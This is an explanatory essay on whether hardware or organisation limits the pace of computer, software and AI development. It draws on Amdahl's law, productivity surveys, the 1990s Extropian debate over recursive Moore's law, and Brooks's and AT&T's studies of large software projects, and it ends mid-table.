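# Hardware or organisation: what limits how fast computers, software and AI are developed

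## Two limits on the speed of development, and how to tell which one binds

Developing a new computer, program or AI model takes months or years, and there are two views about what mainly limits the speed. One is that technology advances about as fast as the available computing hardware allows, because engineers design chips, test programs and train AI models on computers. The other is that the pace in real electronics and software firms depends on meetings, paperwork, budgets and disputes over staff and machines, most of which a faster computer wouldn't change. The difference matters because engineers use computers to design computers. Each faster generation should bring the next one sooner if hardware is the main limit, but most of that gain would be lost if organisation is.

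Experience in chip design supports the first view. Before a chip is manufactured, engineers simulate it in software, and after a round of changes they rerun a large set of tests, known as a regression. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* put the median regression at between 8 and 16 hours, with some teams spending days or weeks on one. An engineer who changes the design in the afternoon learns the next morning whether the change worked. Programmers also wait for builds, the step that turns source code into a running program. According to DX's *Build times and developer productivity*, Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green of Google found in *Build Latency, Predictability, and Developer Productivity* (2023) that even moderate cuts in build time made developers more productive.

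In the second view, organisation holds up development, as when an engineer has worked out a fix and is waiting for someone to approve the cost. Loch and Terwiesch (1999), in *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, followed the development of a climate-control system for a new car. Each change to an already released part needed a new design, a simulation, a cost check by the accountants and a decision by the project manager. Despite strong time pressure, changes took weeks or months, and in extreme cases more than a year. Processing a change rarely took more than two weeks, and it spent most of its time "sitting on someone's desk".

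### What it means for a limit to bind

Both engineers are really waiting, so a delay alone doesn't show which limit binds. The binding limit is the input that would speed up the work now if there were more of it, while more of the others would change little. The idea comes from development economics, and Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, give an example of a limit that turned out not to bind. Ghana and Thailand both expanded schooling greatly after 1970, but incomes boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana, which suggests that something other than years of schooling was holding Ghana back. Santos and Hani add that an input can't be diagnosed in isolation, because it binds only if it is scarcer than the inputs that have to work alongside it.

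A hardware limit is set by the speed, number or supply of machines, including chips, test equipment and factories. An organisational limit is set by how people decide, coordinate, approve, budget and share resources. It differs from a shortage of people. Brooks's law, the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later, describes a team that has enough people but cannot coordinate them. How easily labour can replace machines is a separate question, which economists express as a number called the elasticity of substitution. Either limit lengthens elapsed time, which is the calendar time from start to finish, including waiting. Working time counts only the hours that somebody spends on the job.

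These limits apply to how fast a technology is developed. How fast society adopts it depends separately on prices, habits, regulation and how long old equipment lasts. A chip can take two years to develop and ten to spread, and the ten years are not evidence of what limited its development.

### Amdahl's law

How much could faster computers help a project that consists only partly of computing? The standard answer goes back to Gene Amdahl of IBM, who was arguing against machines built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one after another. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. However many processors shared the rest of the job, the whole could therefore run only five to seven times faster. The original paper contains no equations.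 The formula that now carries Amdahl's name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the original time that goes to one part of the job, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes.

If computing takes three months of a ten-month project, p is 0.3. Computers that are ten times faster cut those three months to about nine days, so the project takes 7.3 months and S is 1.37. With infinitely fast computers, it would take seven months and S would be 1.43. Nearly all the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. A second saves only another eight days, because computing has by then fallen from 30% of the project to 4%. Doing everything else twice as fast, with the original computers, would help more than infinitely fast computers, giving an S of 1.54.

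This is the best short argument for the organisational view, but it assumes that the job stays the same size, which is often false. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, on three physics problems in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to be done sequentially. Amdahl's formula allows such problems a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problems along with the machine. Users normally do the same when they get more power. They choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take as long as before. Gustafson therefore proposed holding the running time constant and asking how much more work fits into it.

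In the ten-month project, a team that keeps its three months of computing but runs ten times as many simulations does 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times as much work by Gustafson's measure, yet finishes on the same day. The extra simulations may add little, or they may speed up development by catching a fault that would have caused months of delay at the factory, a saving that neither formula counts. Siemens found no significant change in regression times between its 2010 and 2012 surveys. One would expect this if teams were using faster machines to run more tests, though chips were also growing more complex in those years.

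The same thing happens when labour, rather than computing, becomes cheaper. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, including exploratory work and conveniences such as interactive charts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of their work separately from their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, according to ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026). These figures are people's own guesses, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people take up tasks that have become easy, many of which were not worth much before.

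### Three tests

Since the formula depends on shares that change, finding the binding limit requires evidence from actual projects. Following Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, Santos and Hani list four signs that economists look for: the scarce input has a high price, growth is higher when there is more of it, firms try hard to do without it, and firms that need little of it thrive. The first two can also serve as tests in engineering firms, and records of working time provide a third.

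The most direct test is to relax one limit and see whether development speeds up. If a firm doubles its computers, changes nothing else and finishes sooner, hardware was binding. Firms rarely change only one thing, though, and even a deliberate experiment can go wrong, as a follow-up study by METR (2026) shows. In early 2025, METR had randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools, and found that tasks took 19% longer with them. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30%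 and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Those who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long a task had taken. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were dropping out, so the true gain was probably larger than measured.

Choosing what to measure is also hard. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job, and inferred that researchers' output had more than doubled, on assumptions that some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute. A null result can also mislead, because if two limits are about equally tight, relaxing either one alone achieves almost nothing,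 and an observer may wrongly dismiss both. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reviews related complaints from economists, one of whom asks why a reformer should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two, while others warn that the method misses constraints that will bind only later.

An easier test is to record where working time goes. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed software developers at Microsoft about their previous week. Meetings and communication took about 12% of it, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. On those numbers, a tool that made coding instantaneous would shorten the week by about a ninth. But only 484 of the 6,000 developers invited gave complete answers. They answered from memory, and all worked at one company during a security drive. The share also depends on what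 counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites the 11% alongside another study's figure of more than 60%, which includes debugging and refactoring (tidying up existing code). Coding and debugging together come to only 20% in the Microsoft survey, so the definition probably does not explain the whole gap.

Broad categories also hide why the work took as long as it did. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, found that verification (checking that a design behaves as it should) takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. That half could be machines running, engineers writing tests, or engineers waiting for a colleague to explain what the chip is supposed to do. The biggest problem for this test is that a record of working time leaves out waiting, which is often most of the elapsed time.

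Another test is what firms would pay to have more of. A firm that pays a high price for extra chips presumably expects them to be worth it, and what it pays is better evidence than what it complains about. But the price reflects competition among all buyers for all uses, including serving customers, which does nothing for development. Quick decisions have no market price, so this test will tend to find hardware limits even where organisational ones are worse. People also pay for comfort as well as speed. The programmers who turned down METR's $50 an hour in effect put a price on their AI tools. But a programmer who did take part, explaining how they chose which tasks to submit, compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is as much about effort as time.

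### Why the two limits are hard to separate

Loch and Terwiesch built a simplified numerical model of the car firm's process, which shows how one delay can involve both kinds of limit. Twenty changes arrive each week. Each needs about five hours of work but takes an average of 56 working hours to get through the process. It spends 25 hours at the simulation step and 20 waiting for the project manager's weekly meeting. The rest goes to design and to purchasing, where a backlog forms because the meeting releases a week's changes all at once.

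The simulation step takes 25 hours because the one engineer who runs the simulations is busy 92.5% of the time, although the line of jobs in front of the simulator makes this look like a hardware limit. When work arrives irregularly, the average wait grows in proportion to u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the engineer is busy. That ratio is 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so a person with enough hours in the week can still have a very long queue. The simulation group spent about a third of its time reworking computer models that other engineers had left too rough. Moving that preparation back to those engineers cuts the simulation step from 25 hours to 8, without new machines or staff.

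Suppose instead that a faster computer had halved the ninety minutes the engineer needs for each simulation. Those ninety minutes are 30% of the five hours of work, the same share as in the ten-month project, so Amdahl's law applied to working time gives a speedup of 1.18. But the engineer would now be busy only about half the time, and by Loch and Terwiesch's formula the simulation step would fall from 25 hours to three or four, making the whole process about 1.6 times faster. Better hardware would have shortened a queue that organisational changes could also have shortened, and someone who saw only the hardware change would conclude that hardware had been the limit all along.

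In most firms, several projects share the same people and equipment. *From Project to Process Management* models product development this way, as a network in which every job is either being worked on or queueing for a resource. Somebody decides the order of the queue. A research team that waits two weeks for processors may be waiting because the firm owns too few or because a manager gave them to another team, and the team cannot tell which from the wait alone. To find out, one has to ask whether sharing out the same machines differently would have sped up the firm's work as a whole. A shortage of machines also creates organisational work, because people hold meetings about who gets them, and a time survey records those hours as communication. Organisational decisions can also prolong a shortage, when a firm could buy enough capacity to end a queue but does not. At the car company, the simulation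 group was permanently short of engineers, yet Loch and Terwiesch treated extra capacity as out of the question for "financial and political reasons".

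## The 1990s dispute over whether faster computers would speed up their own design

In the 1990s, technologists on the Extropians mailing list argued about how far the gains could compound if each generation of computers brought the next one sooner. The list was an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life and mostly welcomed this. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Much of the argument was about the "singularity", Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected very fast progress after that, because such minds could run simulations much faster than a human brain can. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for a collection called *A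 Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the list from 6 to 20 September that year.

### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky put the case for explosive progress in a few lines in November 1996, which Hanson (1996) quoted in order to dispute them. Computer power doubles every two years. Yudkowsky restated this as a doubling every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The restatement changes nothing while the researchers are people, whose brains run at a constant speed. But suppose that programs as capable as people take over the research, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then move to the new machines and think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years last one calendar year. The doubling after that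 takes six months, the next one three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the total never passes four years. After ten doublings the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and about a day and a half is left. Any number of further doublings would fit into that day and a half, which is why Yudkowsky wrote that computer power "goes to infinity". He called the argument "recursive Moore's law".

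Other members questioned the starting figure. Michael Lorrey (1996) put the doubling time at 18 months, which would cut the total to three years. Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that computer power was not doubling steadily, because memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can fetch data) was hardly rising.

Yudkowsky came back to the argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) and wrote it as an equation. Let t be calendar time and y the subjective time that the researchers have spent. If computer speed grows exponentially with research, it equals e^y in suitable units. Researchers who run on those computers accumulate subjective time at the same rate, so

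dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite at the finite time t = C. With a two-year doubling time C is about 2.9 years. It is less than four because here the researchers benefit from every improvement at once, without waiting for the end of a cycle. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the historical record can't settle which kind of time matters. Human researchers experience one year per calendar year, so a steady doubling fits "every two years" and "every two years of research" equally well.

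In terms of Amdahl's law, recursive Moore's law requires p to be 1, meaning that every step between one chip and the next must speed up along with the chip. Yudkowsky (1998) stated roughly this condition during the September debate, saying that progress is proportional to processor speed if problem-solving is the main bottleneck, or if the tools for handling physical things can work equally fast.

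When Hanson criticised the argument that month, Yudkowsky replied that it was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said nothing justified assuming that doubling would continue for ever, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of people. He still defended the scenario as a lower bound, because it left out nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that a lower bound needs defending too, and that the scenario might be much too optimistic in other respects. Hanson was right about the logic, because an estimate that leaves out some favourable factors is not a minimum if it also leaves out unfavourable ones, such as time spent in factories and offices.

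### Computers that already help to design computers

Several members thought the loop was already running. A reply in the 1996 thread listed software chip designers used, including simulators, programs that check a design against the manufacturing rules and programs that lay out the wiring. All of it helped produce better computers and then ran better on them. Damien Sullivan (1998) described a chip C0 that helps design a faster C1, which helps design C2. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, at least within two years. Yet this loop had produced only the familiar steady doubling, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive.

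Sullivan also explained why comparing the world's computers with the world's brains is misleading. Most human intelligence goes on things other than chip design, such as seeing, hearing, throwing crumpled paper into a wastebasket and "surviving office politics". It would be better to compare the thought an Intel engineer can give to chip design with the power of the chips the engineer uses, but Sullivan didn't know how to estimate this. The survey of Microsoft developers' working weeks, from a quarter of a century later, is one attempt to estimate the human part, though it covers programmers rather than chip engineers.

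Hanson saw the same history as evidence against any acceleration. Hanson (1998) wrote that for decades computers had in effect made engineers smarter without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder. This is the best evidence in the debate against recursive Moore's law, since it comes from the industry in question, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the better computers. If Sullivan was right, progress would have slowed badly, so better computers were necessary even if they weren't what limited the pace. Bryan Moss (1998) even suggested that programmers might need AI just to keep software complexity growing at its existing rate. Dan Clemmensen, who took the other side in that exchange, thought that computers had begun to contribute only recently, that productivity in hardware and software development was still "horrible", and that a breakthrough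 was therefore possible.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment that separates these possibilities. Intel's engineers either could use only computers from 1998 or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which gave them the speed but none of the knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to something like nineteen in the first case and seventeen in the second. Ten years of Moore's law makes computers about a hundred times faster. If that saves only one month in eighteen, computing can account for only about 6% of the time between generations.

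A commenter called GenericThinker objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware and also needed modern computers to develop the manufacturing process. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together, at a cost that would still be a small part of its income, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Yudkowsky did not work at Intel and offered to be corrected by anyone who did, so the seventeen-month figure is only a guess, though a notable one from the inventor of recursive Moore's law. As early as December 1998, Yudkowsky had written that Moore's law improves hardware and design software but not brains, and therefore produces no positive feedback. Hanson and Yudkowsky thus agreed that faster computers had not made human engineers develop the next ones sooner, but disagreed about what would happen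 once the engineers themselves ran on the chips.

Finney took a position between them. Hanson had asked why progress had not sped up much over a century in which processors had become far faster. Finney replied that computers might matter only past a threshold. Primitive simulation tools contributed little, he said, and the world's computers still had little power compared with its brains, but in a few decades computers would make up most of the combined computing power. If they could then solve problems as people do, the world's problem-solving ability might grow as much as its computing power. Hanson accepted that computers would make some difference, but saw no reason to think it would be enough for the very rapid growth that Vinge described. Even if progress depended on total computing power, he argued, the existing growth of that power implied a doubling about every two years.

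Under Amdahl's law, Finney's threshold can exist only if computers take over tasks that people used to do, which raises p, the share of the work that faster computers speed up. If computers keep the same tasks, there is no threshold, because the first tenfold improvement in speed brings most of the possible gain. Decades without acceleration are therefore weak evidence against Finney, but they don't support him either, and the threshold could lie anywhere.

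### More researchers and harder problems

Hanson (1998) mainly criticised the link between the amount of thinking and the doubling time, considering two versions of it. In one, the doubling time depends on the thinking power of all humanity, including its computers. But the human population grew for a very long time while computing hardware did not improve, and the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. In the other version, only the people who work on computer hardware count. Their number had grown over the previous half-century, but doubling times had not shrunk in proportion. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures, and economists have since collected them. Hanson also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the doubling time, or that a crowd of computer researchers would have achieved much in 1700.

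This is damaging, but it tests the effect of having more researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on researchers becoming faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Part of the reason is the coordination problem behind Brooks's law. Extra speed does not add to this problem, because a team that thinks twice as fast also holds its meetings in half the time. Extra staff may therefore have done less for Moore's law than extra speed would have.

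The harder design tasks are a more serious problem, because they affect research whether the researchers are faster or more numerous. Billy Brown (1998) argued in the post *Challenge of Design Complexity* that a technology takes more work to improve as it advances, and gave the example of the steeply rising human effort behind each new processor. Brown expected a self-improving AI to advance in sharp jumps, with lulls while it waited for faster hardware.

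Rising difficulty refutes Yudkowsky's argument only if the difficulty of the work grows at least as fast as the computers improve. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed needs 50% more thinking than the last. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, so computer power still becomes infinite, but after eight years instead of four. If each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last, every one takes two years, because the researchers speed up only as fast as the work grows. If the work grows faster than that, progress slows down. Present models of runaway AI research depend on a similar comparison.

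A contributor to a 1996 thread called *Darwinian Extropy* argued that if the doubling rate depended strongly on the number of researchers, firms would hire many more of them, and if it depended strongly on IQ, they would pay a higher premium for it. The contributor thought that good ideas were plentiful, that the big expense was the routine work of trying them out, and that the size of the world market for computers determined how much of that work firms could afford. On this account, the limit is money for experiments rather than computing speed or intelligence. The inference from hiring is not quite safe, though, because a firm gains only part of the benefit when the whole industry moves faster, so it may hire too few researchers even if more of them would help.

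### Work that takes calendar time

Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, came closest to the organisational view. He accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence and that running them faster would be easy. But he argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at the pace of "slower but dominant" organisations. He predicted a surge in progress rather than a singularity. As evidence, he said that businesses had used computers for decades but that productivity gains had become visible only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around them.

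The example is more about using computers than designing them, but the general point applies to both. It applies less well to Yudkowsky's scenario as written, because all the researchers in it are programs, and if everyone in a meeting thinks a thousand times faster, the meeting is a thousand times shorter. More's objection holds where fast minds depend on slow ones, such as a human manager who has to approve the budget, or where the work is physical.

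To illustrate how much such dependence matters, using invented figures, suppose that six months of the first two-year cycle go on meetings, approvals and manufacturing that take the same time however fast the computers are. The other eighteen months halve with each doubling, as in Yudkowsky's version. The nth doubling then takes 6 + 18/2^(n−1) months.

| Doubling | Length with no fixed time (months) | Total so far (months) | Length with six fixed months (months) | Total so far (months) |
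|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 15 | 39 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 8.3 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 47.95 | 6.04 | 96.0 |

The doubling time approaches six months but never falls below it, so growth becomes exponential and computer power never becomes infinite. At four years, when Yudkowsky's series ends, the third doubling is not quite complete. The fixed work takes up a quarter of the first cycle but 84% of the fifth. By then faster computers hardly help, and holding fewer meetings or building a quicker factory would save more time.

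Even so, progress in this version is fast by historical standards. Computers become a thousand times faster in eight years, compared with twenty years at a steady two-year doubling. Any fixed amount of time per cycle, however small, removes the infinite result, but whether the difference would be noticeable depends on how long that time is. With one fixed day per cycle, computer speed would eventually double almost every day. The objection is therefore more effective against the mathematics of recursive Moore's law than against the prediction of very rapid change, which can't be judged without knowing how long the fixed work takes.

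In June 1999 Doug Jones, an engineer at the Rotary Rocket Company, objected on the list that Yudkowsky had ignored the time it takes to make hardware (Jones 1999). Even a prototype wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, takes several weeks to pass through the factory. Jones concluded that computer speed would double at most about once a month. That is still about 18 times as fast as Moore's law, but slow enough to give people some time to prepare. A much faster factory would probably have to be new, and human workers would have to build it.

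Yudkowsky (1999) answered that an AI might bypass the chip factory by emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory, having a protein made from it and receiving the result in about a week. Jones replied that nobody was remotely close to building a processor out of DNA or protein, and that without a quick way to make hardware, a self-improving AI would be "bottlenecked by hardware". Given the technology of the time, Jones had the stronger argument. Faster computers would not relieve the hardware limit he described.

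The fixed time could also explain why the doubling was so regular. The engineer Mark Kryder has suggested that a company needs one to two years of calendar time to conceive, design, test, manufacture and market an improvement, and that engineers can deliver about a factor of two in one round. If so, a technology's doubling time is roughly the length of a company's product cycle, and faster thinking helps only to the extent that it shortens the cycle. But engineers in many other industries go through similar cycles without producing exponential growth.

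Hanson raised a further delay, the time society takes to adopt new ideas. Finney had imagined ideas coming out of laboratories far faster than society could take them up. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one limit on growth. This limit applies mainly to adoption, so it would not stop engineers from designing the next chip. It could still slow them down, because slow sales leave less money for experiments and new factories.

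### What working engineers on the list complained about

The engineers and programmers who described actual delays mostly blamed machines and tools. Jones's employer, Jeff Greason, told stories of sleeping under a desk while monitoring the compilation of the layout for the Pentium, Intel's early-1990s processor. Faster computers would have shortened the compilation. A member posting as mark@unicorn.com (1999) knew of several chips that were months late because they were too complex for the "design tools and processes", a phrase that covers both software and the way people worked. Samantha Atkins (2001) passed on a friend's half-serious theory that large C++ programming projects had driven the rise in desktop speeds, because engineers needed faster machines to finish more than one build a day.

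None of these people named meetings, paperwork or budgets as their main obstacle. The clearest case of an organisational limit was in a news item that a member quoted in 1999, about the American nuclear weapons laboratories Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Some researchers had hoped for a new supercomputer at each laboratory, but budget and political considerations left them with one to share, due in 2004. They would have experienced this as a shortage of hardware, although a decision about money caused it.

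When someone objected that coordinating ever more people and computers would cause friction, Brown replied that automation was replacing slow human interaction with faster exchanges between programs. His reply is plausible for routine messages and orders, but less convincing for the engineering changes at the car company, which had to wait for a manager to accept their cost. The list attracted people who liked to think about technology, so their silence about paperwork is only weak evidence that it caused little delay where they worked.

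### Vinge's doubts about software

Vinge took software very seriously as a possible limit. In September 1998 he ranked the possible futures by likelihood and put a very sudden singularity first. He ranked second a future with no singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. His earlier essay on the *Technological Singularity* had predicted that writing the software for a human-level AI would involve many false starts, and that such an AI would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

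In his reply to the invited comments, Vinge expressed the pessimistic outcome as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of power then adds the same amount of effectiveness, and a thousandfold increase adds about ten times that amount. If hardware power doubles every two years, software improves by the same amount every two years and does not accelerate. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and admitted that it left "effectiveness" undefined.

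A limit of this kind is partly organisational, since large programs need many people who agree on how the parts fit together. Faster computers can make it worse by allowing companies to attempt larger programs. Vinge cited the Y2K problem, the fault in older programs that stored years as two digits, as evidence that complexity could defeat programmers. He thought the way programmers built their largest systems would show which future was coming. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they continued to specify everything in advance, but thought a singularity was more likely if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. Today's AI models are closer to the second approach, because engineers train them instead of writing them out rule by rule.

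## Large software projects at IBM and AT&T

IBM ran into the problem of complexity with OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 computers, three decades before Vinge wondered whether complexity would defeat programmers. Frederick Brooks managed both the hardware and the software projects, the latter from 1964 until he left IBM in 1965. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) set out to explain why the software had been so much harder to manage than the hardware.

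More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, including writers, clerks, secretaries and machine operators as well as programmers. Brooks estimates that it took about 5,000 person-years of work between 1963 and 1966. The product was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate, and it did not perform very well until several releases after the first. In Brooks's experience, large projects fall behind schedule through many losses of half a day or a day. Some of these delays come from hardware, as when lightning hits the power transformer and all the machines stop, or a disk arrives from the factory a week late. Others come from organisation, as when a meeting can't take place because a key person is ill, or executives carry out an audit.

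Teams working on OS/360 kept changing the size, speed and behaviour of their programs, often in ways that affected other teams. The managers therefore gave every programmer a copy of the project workbook, a loose-leaf collection of all the specifications, standards and technical memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick. About 150 changed pages arrived each day, and every programmer had to file them in the right places. Assuming, for illustration, that each page took ten seconds, filing would have taken each programmer 25 minutes a day. For the 100 programmers with copies in IBM's Manhattan offices, that would equal the working time of about five people.

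The project then switched to microfiche, sheets of film that hold many pages in miniature. The workbook shrank from three cubic feet to a sixth of a cubic foot, and updates came in hundred-page chunks. Brooks reckons that this saved a million dollars, even after the cost of a reader for each office. Better equipment had eased the organisational burden of filing, but programmers still had to read the changes and work out what they meant. Brooks worried that they would now skip the changes, because filing paper by hand had forced them to look at it.

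### Brooks's law

Why should a bigger team need so much more paper? In a team of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, once from each end, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of 10 people has 45 pairs who may need to agree on something. A team of 50 is five times as large but has 1,225 pairs, about 27 times as many. A team of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs.

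Nobody on OS/360 talked to all the others. If 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 4,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 pairs of leaders, which together make up less than 2% of all possible pairs. Brooks says the purpose of organisation is to reduce communication in this way, but adds that a hierarchy is a poor match for the conversations people need, which is why firms also have committees and task forces. The formula therefore gives a maximum, and how close a project comes to it depends on how well managers and designers have divided the work.

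Brooks's law says that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because of the effort that this communication and training take. Brooks illustrates it with three people who have four months for a job of twelve person-months. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work to do in two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two do two person-months of work. The team of five then has one month to do the remaining seven person-months. The team also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

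The conclusion depends on how much work it takes to redivide and retest the job, which the example doesn't quantify. If training were the only extra work, five people would finish the remaining seven person-months in 1.4 months. The whole job would take 4.4 months, compared with five for the original three people. Redividing and retesting would have to add three person-months to cancel out the newcomers' contribution, and more than that to delay the job. The added work also matters less when more of the job remains. With 36 person-months to go, the original three would need another year. Adding two people would cut that to about eight and a half months, even with the same time lost to training, redividing and retesting.

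So Brooks's law applies when people are added late to work that is hard to divide. Brooks introduced it with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and wrote just before the example that adding people "may or may not help". He also cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can grow by about 30% a year without damaging the informal contacts it depends on.

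Brooks's law is not an argument for small teams. IBM needed a large team to write OS/360, despite the meetings and paperwork this required. Brooks imagined giving the job to ten excellent programmers. He assumed they would be seven times as productive as mediocre ones, and seven times as productive again because they had fewer people to consult. They would still have needed ten years, by which time the product might have been obsolete.

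A deeper objection is that the amount of communication needed depends on the design of the program as well as the number of people. David Parnas of Carnegie Mellon University proposed showing programmers only the details of their own part and defining exactly how the parts would exchange information. Fewer pairs of programmers would then need to talk, and a newcomer would have less to learn. Brooks thought the definitions would never be perfect and called reliance on them "a recipe for disaster". Twenty years later, in the book's second edition, he admitted that Parnas had been right.

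Productivity figures from the time are consistent with the idea that coordination slows programmers down, but they don't isolate its effect. According to Brooks, Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that programmers produced about 10,000 instructions a year where there were very few interactions among programmers and parts of the system, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. John Harr of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported a similar gap in the software for a telephone exchange. The 83 programmers on a control program averaged 515 words of finished code per person-year, while the nine on a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, averaged 2,230. But control programs are also harder to write, and Brooks admits that one can't tell whether they needed more people because they were difficult or took longer because they had more people.

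Effort also seems to grow faster than program size even when a programmer works alone. Brooks cites an experiment in which single programmers finished a program of half the size in less than a quarter of the time. Some of the extra effort that seems to come from having a large team therefore comes from the size of the program.

### Half a working week at ICL

Charles Portman managed a software division in Manchester for the British computer maker ICL. Jobs there took about twice as long as estimated, although experienced teams had estimated the hours for several hundred separate subtasks. Brooks relates that Portman asked the teams to keep daily logs, which showed that programming and debugging filled only half the working week. This accounted for the entire error, because the teams had assumed they would have the whole week for that work.

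The other half went on machine downtime, short, higher-priority unrelated jobs, meetings, paperwork, company business, sickness, personal time and so on. Most of these are organisational, but downtime is a hardware limit, and Brooks does not say how much time each item took. If the machines were down for one day a week, perfectly reliable ones would have raised programming time from two and a half days to three and a half, a gain of 40%. If they were down for one hour a week, the gain would have been about 5%. A faster computer that broke down as often would not have recovered any of the downtime, though it might have sped up debugging in the other half of the week.

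Brooks says his own experience confirmed Portman's figure, and mentions an unpublished 1964 study in which programmers spent only 27% of their time productively. More recent surveys also find that coding takes up less than half of the week.

### A year of diaries at AT&T

In the early 1990s AT&T had about 3,000 software developers working on a telephone-switching system with more than 10 million lines of code. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, asked 13 of them, from four departments, to keep a diary for a year. Their main assignments were features, the units of the system that customers would pay for. For each block of time, the developers recorded whether they were working on the assigned feature, had been reassigned to something more urgent, were waiting for a resource, or had chosen to do other work.

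Elapsed time was about 2.5 times working time, so developers were working on a given feature only 40% of the time. *Understanding Software Development* (Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, 1994), a fuller account of the study, explains that the other 60% includes weekends. If nobody worked at weekends, 40% of all days would be 56% of weekdays, which is close to Portman's half.

Developers spent time away from a feature mainly because they were reassigned to other projects. Customers were using the system while AT&T was changing it, so developers had to deal with urgent faults and adapt features for particular customers. Priorities also changed. Developers spent much less time waiting for a resource, but Perry and colleagues suspect that the diaries understate this time. Most of the developers had two projects at once and could switch to the second when the first got stuck. They would then record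 the time as other work, even though they had switched because they were waiting.

*Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, an earlier pilot study by Bradac, Perry and Votta, gives a better idea of what people waited for. It used logbooks, personal diaries and management records to reconstruct 30 months of one lead engineer's work on a feature that involved both hardware and software. Each day was classified by what took up most of it. The engineer made progress on about 40% of weekdays. The rest were divided as follows.

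| What the engineer was waiting for | Share of weekdays |
|---|---|
| A review of the work | 9.2% |
| An expert | 3.1% |
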